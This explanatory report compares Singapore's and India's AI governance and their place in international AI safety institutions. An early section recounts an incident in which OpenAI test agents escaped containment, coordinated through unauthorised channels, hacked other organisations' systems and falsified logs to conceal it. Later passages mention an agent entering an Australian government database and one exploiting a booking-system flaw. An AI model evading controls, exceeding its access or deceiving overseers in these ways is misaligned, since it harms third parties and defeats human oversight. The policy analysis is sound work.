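# Singapore and India in AI governance: national policy, regional leadership and their part in global AI safety institutions

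## What does international governance of catastrophic AI risk consist of today?

International AI governance consists of the summits, expert panels, agreements and organisations through which governments try to manage AI across borders. Governance of the gravest risks is recent and limited. No treaty specifically covers the most capable models, and no international body can inspect the companies that build them. Singapore and India are both active in international AI governance, although neither has a company that competes with the leading American and Chinese developers. What they can contribute depends a good deal on which institutions exist and what work those institutions leave undone.

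Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a handful of companies build, most of them American or Chinese. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass casualties or the collapse of vital systems, and there are two main routes to it. One is misuse. France argued at the UN Security Council in September 2026 that AI makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to get in the cyber, biological and chemical fields, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The other is loss of control, a situation in which AI systems act against human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, warned the UN General Assembly of both that month, as CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*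 reported. (He added economic, social and political upheaval, which is a serious worry but mostly a different one.)

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 the American company OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several of its models. The models ran as AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. They had reduced safeguards and ran behind controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, got online and entered other organisations' systems. Scientific American reported in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that they compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and parts of Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts open-source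 models and datasets. The main driver was an internal OpenAI research model.

Nearly 700 agents took part and falsified logs to try to conceal what they were doing, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A UN scientific panel later described how they had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* that OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical findings on 26 August, with some details still undisclosed.

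The harm fell far short of a catastrophe, and the reduced safeguards make the incident a poor guide to how an ordinary product behaves. But it does show where narrow rules would fail. The model involved was not on sale, so rules covering only released products would have missed it. The victim was a different company from the developer and could as easily have been in another country. Outsiders waited weeks for a technical account, much of which came from the company responsible.

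### Summits, institutes and the UN

According to the Center on International Cooperation, governments were responding at three scales by late September: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China, and the UN's universal but still new processes. The most visible coalition formed around a call for control of frontier AI initiated by Finland and Norway. Singapore joined the call at its launch, but India did not.

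The series of international AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and reached New Delhi in 2026, is older than any of these responses. The summits bring leaders together for a few days, while the technical work happens elsewhere. The International AI Safety Report gathers scientific evidence on advanced AI and its risks. AI safety institutes are publicly backed bodies that test advanced models and research their risks, usually without regulatory powers. They cooperate through an international network, partly through joint exercises in which several countries' institutes run the same tests on the same models to compare methods and results.

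At the UN, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is where governments discuss how to respond. The panel's description of the Hugging Face incident came out as the General Assembly opened in September, about two months after the event, which is quick for a UN body. Member states' interest in AI has also grown fast. In that session's general debate, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier.

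Countries disagree on what the UN should do about AI risk. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems, including loss of control. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned there that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China accepts the UN as the main channel for governing AI but remains wary of agendas it regards as Western, according to *Don't wait for consensus on AI governance*, an article in The Indian Express by a lawyer and digital rights researcher. China has also been building its own organisation.

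### China's World AI Cooperation Organisation

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) on 16 July 2026. The founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Brunei and Iran, signed at the end of July (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). The total was 38 by 19 August (Stanciuc, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, 2026).

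WAICO is based in Shanghai and is open to any interested country. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes its purpose as international cooperation and global governance that keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. The more specific plans lean towards development and include matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, coordinating national strategies and technical standards, and helping developing countries build their capabilities. At the conference where WAICO was launched, the hosts also announced 5,000 AI training places for developing countries, according to Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026).

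WAICO's standards work is probably the most relevant part for catastrophic risk, since a standard could in principle cover how developers test and contain frontier models. Nothing China has announced so far commits WAICO to such a standard. The organisation is also not yet fully running. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China became the first founding member to approve the agreement only in November, and that preparations were continuing.

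### The US–China incident channel

The arrangement most directly relevant to an event like the Hugging Face break-in is between only the United States and China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng held a first round of AI talks in New York on 20 September 2026, as part of the two countries' existing trade consultations. Five days later, at the end of a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). China's Ministry of Commerce confirmed both (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

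The White House used the term "super intelligence" and said the leaders had agreed on it, but China's list of outcomes kept "artificial intelligence". In The Indian Express' *In great powers' AI race, New Delhi's place will depend on capabilities*, a former Indian ambassador to China pointed out this mismatch, called the package modest, and argued that neither side wants to slow frontier AI development.

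Two months later, the two governments still lacked much of what they would need to alert each other to AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that a likely trigger for an alert would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Each government would first need a domestic system that obliges major AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and they would need technical staff to send and receive the alerts.

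Before travelling to China in November, Bessent spoke of sharing testing methods and setting up direct alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not say who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi then met again. Bessent said on television that they agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. By early December neither government had publicly confirmed that the incident channel was working.

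So the channel is best seen as a promise to build something, though it may still be very valuable. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested that September's limited results might be close to the most the two governments' relationship allows. He also suggested that talking could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence between them.

### Seven functions

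These bodies overlap in some places and leave large gaps in others. The gaps are easier to see from a list of the work that needs doing. Seven functions cover most of it: scientific assessment, testing methods and standards, incident reporting, verification, convening states when a model crosses a capability threshold, building capacity in poorer countries, and securing legitimacy. This list has no official standing, but most of the functions appear in Balakrishnan's speech or the Finnish–Norwegian call, and capacity building is a priority of WAICO.

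Scientific assessment means establishing what models can do and what harm they might cause, in a form that governments with different outlooks will accept. It is probably the best covered of the seven, since the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report both address it. Balakrishnan suggested starting with it because countries can cooperate on science even while they disagree about how to govern AI.

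Testing is harder to share because two institutes can examine the same model and get different results if they give it different tools or more time. They need common methods before their results can be compared. Standards go further and specify which tests a developer must run and what counts as passing. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents escaped during a safety test, so a useful standard would have to cover how to contain a model during testing as well as what to measure.

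Incident reporting needs the chain Triolo described, from company to government and from one government to another. The US–China channel would cover only the last link, and only between those two countries. It would not help other countries in cases like Australia's, where the prime minister disclosed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database.

Verification means checking that a company or country is keeping a commitment, rather than trusting that it is. Balakrishnan thought countries might need an AI institution with some of the functions of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies nuclear commitments. One obstacle is that AI developers have made few commitments precise enough to check. Leading American AI companies recently signed an Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House, promising internal controls, independent evaluation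 and oversight by a board committee. As the lawyer in The Indian Express pointed out, the accord specifies neither the standards nor how anyone would enforce them.

A capability threshold is a defined level of dangerous ability in a model that triggers extra safeguards or consultation between governments. The Finnish–Norwegian call is for standards, verification and a way to convene states when a model crosses such a threshold, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. At present, states meet when someone with the power to call a meeting chooses to. The Security Council discussed frontier AI because France held the presidency and wanted the subject on the agenda. By then, AI agents had already broken into other organisations' systems. With an agreed threshold, governments could meet before the damage occurs, provided that someone can measure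 the ability and the developer reports it.

Capacity building matters for catastrophic risk because a government gains little from test results or alerts if it has nobody who can interpret the results or act on the alerts. Training people to use AI does not by itself give them these skills, so WAICO's 5,000 training places might help a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what the courses teach.

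Legitimacy means that states, including those that had no part in building the technology, are willing to accept an arrangement as theirs to follow. Balakrishnan said that any arrangement must give all countries a meaningful role. The former Indian ambassador was more direct about the fear behind that demand, warning that rules on frontier risk could follow the pattern of the nuclear order, where risk reduction between leading powers became a basis for discriminatory controls on others. Legitimacy also conflicts with speed and reach. The UN includes every state, but the United States rejects a governing role for it. The US–China talks include the two governments with the most influence over frontier developers but exclude all others.

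### Where Singapore and India belong

Singapore and India are both members of the UN, and each has its own AI safety institute. Singapore also belongs to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose members have split over the China-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Indonesia, Malaysia, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar were founders but Singapore was not, according to The Business Times' *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses*. The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc* (2026) reports Singapore's position from a parliamentary answer: it was considering an invitation to join. India belongs to BRICS, a grouping of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia, and also takes its arguments on AI to the G20 group of major economies.

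| Body | Singapore | India | Position as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, including its AI processes | Member state | Member state | September 2026 |
| Regional or political grouping | ASEAN | BRICS; hosted a leaders' summit in New Delhi | September 2026 |
| WAICO | Not a member; considering an invitation | Not a member; former ambassador thinks joining unlikely | September 2026 |
| US–China incident channel | Outside; two-party arrangement | Outside; two-party arrangement | November 2026 |

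If Singapore accepts its invitation to join the Chinese organisation WAICO, it could lose its place in Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on secure supply chains for AI. Singapore became a founding signatory of Pax Silica in December 2025. Reuters reported in August that Washington was preparing to warn about a dozen countries that joining WAICO would shut them out of Pax Silica. The minister responsible, Josephine Teo, told Parliament on 9 September that ASEAN had no common position on either group, and that Singapore would weigh the invitation alongside its wider dealings with China and its other international work on AI.

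## How does Singapore govern AI at home?

Singapore has no law written specifically for AI. The government guides the technology through free testing tools, a national strategy that promotes adoption, and voluntary frameworks that it encourages organisations to follow but does not enforce with legal penalties. Older laws on data, fraud and employment cover AI as they cover any other tool, and Parliament has added statutes for specific harms, such as faked videos of election candidates. Nearly all of these measures address organisations that use AI rather than the companies that build frontier models.

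### Strategy and agencies

Singapore's first national AI strategy, in November 2019, set out a few projects for the state to lead, in areas such as freight planning, border clearance and chronic disease. The second, *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (2023), was much broader. Its two goals were to reach excellence in selected areas of AI and to equip people and businesses to use the technology with confidence. It listed 15 actions for the next three to five years, including attracting start-up accelerators and raising the number of AI practitioners to 15,000. It covered governance under one of ten "enablers", a trusted environment that would make Singapore a preferred place to develop and deploy AI.

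In February 2026 the government set up a National AI Council, which Prime Minister Lawrence Wong chairs. It oversees "missions" in advanced manufacturing, financial services, connectivity and healthcare, which together make up more than 40% of GDP, according to Tech Edition's *Singapore updates national AI strategy with sector missions and stronger governance* (2026). Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, called her May 2026 update to the national AI strategy a "double-click" rather than a reboot.

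The finance missions have since become more specific. According to The Business Times' *Singapore unveils national AI missions for finance amid US chip restrictions* (2026), they aim to catch financial crime across banks, widen small firms' access to credit and make transactions by AI agents safe. Five banks already pool transaction data securely so that models can spot scam patterns that no single bank would see. To encourage adoption, businesses will be able to claim a 400% tax deduction on up to S$50,000 of qualifying AI spending a year in 2027 and 2028, according to *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* (2026), a guide by the law firm Mayer Brown for companies entering the market.

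The council that pushes AI adoption also gives strategic direction on AI risk, so it has a large say in how cautious to be. This could get safeguards into projects early, but it could also leave nobody at the top whose main job is to object.

Below the council, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) makes AI policy, and its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) writes the frameworks and testing guides. The Cyber Security Agency (CSA) sets security requirements for essential services. The Government Technology Agency (GovTech) builds and tests AI inside the public service. Sector regulators oversee their own industries, most visibly the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial supervisor. Singapore also has an AI safety institute, which is not a regulator.

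### The model frameworks

The first Model AI Governance Framework came out in January 2019. It asked organisations to make automated decisions explainable, transparent and fair, to give named people responsibility for them, and to decide how far a human should be involved in each kind of decision. The second edition, a year later, added company examples and came with a self-assessment guide. DBS, HSBC, Visa and Microsoft had adopted the framework by April 2023, according to the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence Governance in Singapore* (2023). (The ministry took its present name in 2024.)

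Both editions were written mainly for systems that score or classify, such as a model that helps a bank decide on loans. The framework for generative AI, which followed in May 2024, covered models that produce text, images and code, and gave developers more guidance. It addressed training data, security, incident reporting, independent testing, the labelling of AI-made content and safety research. Of Singapore's frameworks, it applies most directly to frontier companies, though it is no more binding on them than the others are.

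Teo launched the framework for AI agents at Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) described it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind in the world. It is for organisations that deploy agents, whether built in-house or bought. Agents can change a database or make a payment, so the framework is largely about limiting their actions and keeping a person answerable for them.

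IMDA revised its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The current version adds case studies and a discussion of risks that arise when many agents interact. Agents may coordinate without being told to, and a group of them can behave in ways that testing each one alone would not predict. The Hugging Face incident happened within weeks of the last changes to the text. The framework gives a much milder example, in which pricing agents at rival firms settle on higher prices.

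### AI Verify and the testing kits

The AI Verify toolkit turns principles such as fairness and robustness into standardised checks that companies can apply to their AI systems. Software tests measure, for instance, whether a model makes more errors for one group of people than for another, or whether small changes to an input disrupt its output. A set of questions covers the company's own processes. In October 2023 IMDA and the US standards agency NIST finished mapping AI Verify against NIST's risk framework, according to the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Government's Approach and Policy on Governing Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development* (2023). The mapping should save companies that follow both some duplicated work.

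AI Verify began as a self-testing tool, and companies that test themselves can choose easy tests. In October 2026 the AI Verify Foundation, which looks after the toolkit, began accrediting outside testers. The first five were AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). Accreditation lasts a year and covers only the kinds of testing a firm has shown it can do competently. The scheme helps businesses find qualified testers but does not require them to hire one.

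IMDA's testing starter kits are more practical. An earlier kit covers applications built on large language models, such as chatbots, and one released in October 2026 covers agents. The agent kit has four steps: identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, then keep monitoring and retesting. Testers examine what an agent did throughout a task as well as the outcome. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an agent that exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system to remove another person from a waitlist. A test that checked only whether the user got a booking might well have passed the agent.

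### A customer-service agent, step by step

Suppose an online retailer wants an AI agent to answer customers' questions, look up their orders, change delivery addresses and issue refunds. Under the agentic framework, the retailer would work through four "dimensions".

The first is to assess and limit the risks before building anything. The retailer asks how bad a mistake would be and how likely one is. Looking up an order is low-risk because the agent only reads data. A refund is riskier because the agent moves money that may be hard to get back. Customers' messages are also a risk, because a malicious customer could hide instructions in one to trick the agent into revealing someone else's address. So the retailer gives the agent only the tools it needs and access only to the records of the customer it is serving. It also gives the agent its own identity, linked to a responsible person, so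 that staff can trace each action.

One of IMDA's case studies shows how to sort the tasks. Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, scored every type of internal IT request on how severe an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Similarly, the retailer could let its agent answer order queries alone and prepare large refunds for a person to approve, but bar it from customers' saved payment details.

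The second dimension is human accountability. The retailer decides which manager answers for the agent and uses its contract with the vendor to settle who is responsible for security and faults. It then chooses when the agent must stop and wait for approval. The framework suggests such checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as a payment above a set amount. Where possible, the payment system should block the refund until someone approves it. An instruction in the agent's prompt is weaker because the agent may fail to follow it or an attacker may get around it.

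Approval can also become a formality because of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has usually been right. The updated framework therefore suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take. A supervisor who approves 300 refunds in a row, each within two seconds, is probably not reviewing them.

Technical controls are the third dimension. Before launch, the retailer tests whether the agent completes tasks accurately, follows the refund policy and uses the right tools. Testers also try to make it do forbidden things, to check that the restrictions hold. The retailer releases the agent to a few customers at first, logs what it does and watches for odd behaviour.

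The fourth dimension concerns the people who use the agent. Customers should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do and which of their data it can see. They also need a human they can contact, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The retailer's staff need training to supervise the agent and enough practice to handle complaints themselves if it fails.

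This is good advice for a retailer, and it would prevent many ordinary accidents. It would be less reliable against a highly capable system working around its controls, because it depends on access limits holding and logs being accurate. Neither was true in the Hugging Face incident. The framework also mostly doesn't cover developers testing unreleased models.

### What binds and what does not

| Measure | What it covers | Legal force |
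|---|---|---|
| Model AI Governance Frameworks, AI Verify, testing kits | Good practice in building, testing and using AI | Voluntary |
| Health ministry's AI guidelines | AI in healthcare | Guidance |
| MAS guidelines on AI risk | All financial institutions and all types of AI | Supervisory expectations, phased in from October 2027 |
| Personal Data Protection Act | Personal data that AI systems collect, use or disclose | Binding |
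| Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act | Digitally generated or manipulated content about candidates | Binding during elections |
| Online Criminal Harms Act | Scams and other online crimes, including those that use AI | Binding |
| Cybersecurity duties | Operators of critical information infrastructure | Binding |

When Singapore's government is convinced of a specific harm, it legislates, as its election law shows. In 2024, before the 2025 general election, Parliament amended the law to ban online advertising during elections that realistically shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not say or do, whether it was made with AI or ordinary editing software. The Online Criminal Harms Act also applies regardless of the technology used, so the police can use its powers to disrupt scams whether or not they were written with AI. MDDI (2025) listed the then-forthcoming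 Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Bill among its "targeted interventions" for specific risks.

The rules for banks and insurers fall between guidance and law. MAS issued guidelines for every financial institution on 7 October 2026, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*. Boards must oversee AI risk, and institutions remain accountable for AI they buy from others. If an institution cannot reduce the risk of an outside service to an acceptable level, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. From October 2027, each institution should also have an inventory of its AI uses that lists the people responsible for each one, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. The requirements for rigorous testing and monitoring follow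 a year later.

Breaching MAS guidelines is not in itself an offence, but MAS considers compliance when it assesses an institution's risk. Because MAS also licenses banks, they have good reason to care about its opinion. The guidelines could therefore change behaviour more than IMDA's frameworks do, even though neither carries a fine.

Cybersecurity duties matter most for catastrophes in which attackers use AI to shut down power, water or hospitals. Operators of critical information infrastructure, the computer systems behind essential services, must report serious cyber incidents and carry out regular audits and risk assessments. CSA has recently strengthened its requirements for them. A new Digital Infrastructure Bill would also license major cloud providers and data centres, according to Withers' *Singapore Business Updates* (2026). Its stated purposes are security, resilience and environmental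 sustainability, so it would govern how well these facilities and services run rather than which AI models run on them.

These laws protect possible victims and punish some kinds of misuse. But none requires a frontier developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, keep it contained or tell Singapore's government if it escapes.

### Teo's reply of 6 October 2026

Members of Parliament asked about AI risks after the Australian health database breach. *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026) called the breach the first known case of AI hacking a government network. Teo's written reply to the members is the fullest public account of how Singapore's government thinks about severe AI risk.

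According to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, Teo wrote in October that the government neither dismisses "catastrophic or even extinction-level" risks from AI nor assumes that they will occur. It monitors the evidence, builds the technical ability to understand advanced systems, and works with other countries on measures against severe risks as the evidence develops. In February, an MP had asked about damage from "rogue sentient AI", and MDDI (2026) answered that the government had not done studies specifically on sentient AI. Teo took the gravest risks more seriously in the October reply, but the questions were different, so this does not prove that the government changed its mind.

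Waiting for evidence works reasonably well for scams and ordinary hacking, where people can learn what to fix from smaller incidents first. It works less well for a catastrophe, because the first conclusive evidence might be the catastrophe itself. The approach would be safer if the government decided beforehand which warning signs would make it act, but Teo did not name any.

Teo said the government presumes that malicious actors will use AI to do harm more cheaply, quickly and at scale. The government also limits what its own AI agents can do. Before a public agency deploys one, officials consider which systems and data it can reach, what it may do, and what would happen if it did something unintended. She said no agency had reported a cyberattack by an unsupervised AI agent.

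For essential services and other high-risk uses, the government is studying whether to add four safeguards:

- more rigorous testing
- independently verifiable evidence that safety measures work
- tighter controls on deployment
- stronger regulatory oversight

Requiring independently verifiable evidence would probably be the biggest change from current practice, because the voluntary frameworks let a company test its own system and keep the results private. The requirement would be a modest domestic form of verification, and the accredited testing firms could do some of the checking. But Teo listed only possibilities and did not commit the government to any of them.

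The government is also examining how to use its existing channels for reporting cyber incidents to identify those that involve AI, and whether it needs further reporting arrangements. This would help with the first step of incident reporting for an international system. However, organisations can report only the incidents they notice. In the Australian case, OpenAI took months to tell the government about the breach, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*. A reporting duty that applied only to victims would not address that delay.

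Teo also explained why Singapore asks frontier developers for information and access to their models where appropriate, but does not make access compulsory. She said that access alone does not give a complete picture of the risks, and that a rigid requirement could lead companies to cooperate less or share less information.

The first reason is true, but it supports requiring more information along with access, rather than requiring neither. A model's risks also depend on the tools it can use, its safeguards and how the company runs it, which an outside tester may not see.

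The second reason is stronger, particularly for a small country. A company could decide that Singapore's market is not worth the trouble, or share only what the law requires and stop the informal conversations that are often more useful. But voluntary cooperation lets the company decide what to share and when, and it may share least when it has most to hide. Companies have also resisted some duties less than the argument implies. On the day of Teo's reply, OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome laws requiring them to report data breaches by their AI agents, and acknowledged that such reporting was currently voluntary. Compulsory incident reporting might therefore damage companies' goodwill towards Singapore much less than compulsory access would.

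### The argument over voluntary guidance

The main domestic criticism is that guidance without penalties is too weak where a failure would do serious harm. Careful companies are the most likely to follow it, while a company in a hurry can ignore it and may gain an advantage over competitors that spend time on tests and approvals.

Several MPs have asked the government when it would introduce binding rules. In May 2026 Sylvia Lim of the opposition Workers' Party asked what would turn the agentic framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) did not name a trigger, replying that agents and suitable safeguards were still evolving and that it would keep monitoring and adjust the framework as necessary. In July Alex Yeo asked which thresholds would justify regulation, and MDDI (2026) answered that this depends on how an organisation deploys the technology, the kind of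 harm, and whether existing measures already address that harm. In August Cai Yinzhou asked whether requirements for high-consequence uses would become mandatory, and MDDI (2026) referred him to the July answer.

The government has a reasonable case for going slowly. Existing laws already cover many harms, as argued in the July reply, and employers that use AI to choose staff will still have to comply with the coming Workplace Fairness Act. Guidelines also let regulators learn what works before they fix it in law. The agentic framework needed a substantial revision after four months, which suggests that a detailed statute written in January would soon have become outdated. Rules on well-known companies would also not stop every malicious user. Teo pointed out on 2 October that such users can turn to openly available models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards,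 according to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable*.

In October 2025 the ministry told Parliament that many of the risks of agents were extensions of existing challenges, that existing rules applied, and that it was reviewing how to strengthen them. A year later Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state at MDDI, gave MPs almost the same answer. In between, the government had published the agentic framework and expanded its own trials, but agents' capabilities had grown much faster than the duties of those who build or deploy them.

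The government was similarly cautious on 4 November, when the MP Tin Pei Ling proposed a national registry where anyone could check an AI agent's identity and what it is authorised to do. Jasmin Lau, another senior minister of state, supported the aim and described several related projects, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). MAS is developing a system to check an agent's identity and authority before it completes a financial transaction. IMDA is exploring with Google, Cloudflare and others whether the internet's domain name system could help identify agents. GovTech is building a register of the agents that public agencies use and the officers responsible for them. The government will assess later whether it needs a national registry as well.

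Finance offers the best evidence that guidance can become firmer over time. MAS consulted on its AI guidelines in November 2025, issued them eleven months later, and gave institutions another one to two years to meet them in full. That pace is sensible for managing a bank's AI but slow for frontier models. MAS also had an advantage that is hard to copy, because it already licensed and supervised every institution the guidelines cover. No Singaporean regulator has that kind of relationship with a frontier AI developer.

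## How does India govern AI at home, and will it pass an AI law?

India, like Singapore, has no general AI law. It relies on older statutes, sector regulators and voluntary guidance, which its government maintained were enough until it changed its position during 2026. On 8 October the minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month as the basis for regulating AI, but it had not appeared by 6 December. India will probably legislate in some form, but a new law is unlikely to be in force before 2028.

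### Building AI before regulating it

NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published India's first national AI strategy in June 2018. The strategy focused on what AI could do for agriculture, health, education, cities and transport, according to the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). Later policy has kept that emphasis on using AI.

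The government tried once to control AI models before release, and quickly backed down. On 1 March 2024 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued an advisory telling online platforms to get explicit government permission before offering untested or unreliable models to people in India. Start-ups and investors protested, and lawyers doubted that an advisory could create such a duty. On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement but still asked platforms to label such models as possibly unreliable. This reversal may help explain why the government has been so wary of approvals and licences in its later guidance.

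On 7 March, between the two advisories, the Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main programme for developing AI. Its budget is Rs 10,371.92 crore (about US$1.25 billion at the time) over five years.

| Part of the mission | Five-year budget (Rs crore) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre, for Indian models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
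| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

Safety received about 0.2% of the funding, a very small sum for a country of India's size. The figure could understate the resources available to researchers, who may also be able to use the mission's computers for safety work.

The computing budget subsidises access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. The original goal was at least 10,000 GPUs. By February 2026 the total exceeded 38,000, against a target of 100,000, according to PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary from the government's press office. Another PIB document from that month gave the price as Rs 65 an hour, less than one US dollar. By June the total was over 45,000, according to a review of the past year's policy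 in Mint (2026).

Kumari reported in *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* that by July the government had allocated 9.3 million GPU-hours to 237 projects, equivalent to running 45,000 GPUs for less than nine days. Spreading modest amounts of computing across many users is a sensible way to encourage adoption, but it won't produce a frontier model.

By July, the mission had also selected 20 proposals for "sovereign" models, up from 12 start-ups in February. Indian organisations develop these models so that the country depends less on foreign ones. Twelve proposals are for large language models and eight are for small ones. The start-up Sarvam has built a model with 105 billion parameters and plans one with a trillion. Other projects cover speech, video and healthcare.

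Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source* pointed out that India still imports chips. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, told reporters in October that the government was using a mix of measures to preserve strategic autonomy, India's policy of avoiding commitments that tie it to one bloc or limit its freedom to develop technology. This policy also affects regulation, because strict rules for every developer would bind Indian start-ups as well as the foreign companies they hope to replace.

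### The guidelines of November 2025

MeitY released its main statement on governing AI, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), on 5 November 2025. A committee of officials, academics and people from law and technology wrote it. An earlier draft had drawn more than 2,500 public submissions. The Guidelines are a voluntary framework that generally has sector regulators govern the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

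The committee took its seven principles, or sutras, from a report for the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, and adapted them for other sectors. Under them, AI should be trustworthy, centred on people, fair, easy to understand, and safe enough to withstand shocks without harming the environment. Someone should answer for what each system does, and innovation should normally come before restraint.

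Most of these principles are hard to disagree with. "Innovation over restraint" sets the clearest priority, favouring responsible innovation over caution when all other things are equal. Other things are rarely equal when a risk is catastrophic, so the principle leaves room for restraint. But the committee gave regulators no method for deciding when a risk is serious enough to justify restraint.

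The recommendations cover six areas: infrastructure, capacity building, policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability, and institutions. The first two mostly extend the IndiaAI Mission's work on computing, data and training.

The committee concluded that a separate AI law was not needed "given the current assessment of risks". Existing statutes cover many harms. For example, a person who uses a deepfake to impersonate someone can face action under the Information Technology Act and the criminal code. The committee also saw gaps. It wanted a review of the law against prenatal sex selection, because AI that reads medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus. The Information Technology Act dates from 2000, and its definition of an "intermediary" is broad enough to include search engines and cyber cafes, but it is unclear how that definition applies to a system that writes its own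 answers.

#### Loss of control

The committee sorted AI risks into malicious use, bias and discrimination, transparency failures, systemic risks such as market concentration, loss of control, and threats to national security. It warned that advanced systems might create covert protocols or work together in ways that cause loss of control. The Hugging Face incident eight months later showed that this was a good warning, particularly from a country with no frontier developer.

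The remedies are more ordinary. People should be able to review or override an AI system at critical decision points. Where a system acts too fast for that, as in high-speed share trading, automatic circuit breakers should stop it. Critical sectors should also test and monitor their systems and keep audit trails.

These measures would help a bank or an electricity company that runs AI on its own computers. They would do little about an agent that escapes from a foreign developer's test, because the Indian victim would have no way to turn it off. The committee also wanted risk assessments based on evidence of actual harm, and told regulators to give priority to "real and present harm". This approach has the same weakness on catastrophic risk as Singapore's evidence-led approach.

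#### Graded liability

The committee proposed to grade each party's liability by what it did, how much risk it should have expected and how much care it took. Suppose a hospital uses an Indian start-up's tool, built on an American company's model, and the tool recommends a dangerous dose of medicine. The start-up might bear most of the liability if it never tested the tool on prescriptions, and the hospital might bear more if it ignored a warning to have a doctor check every dose. The American company could be liable if it knew of the fault and kept quiet.

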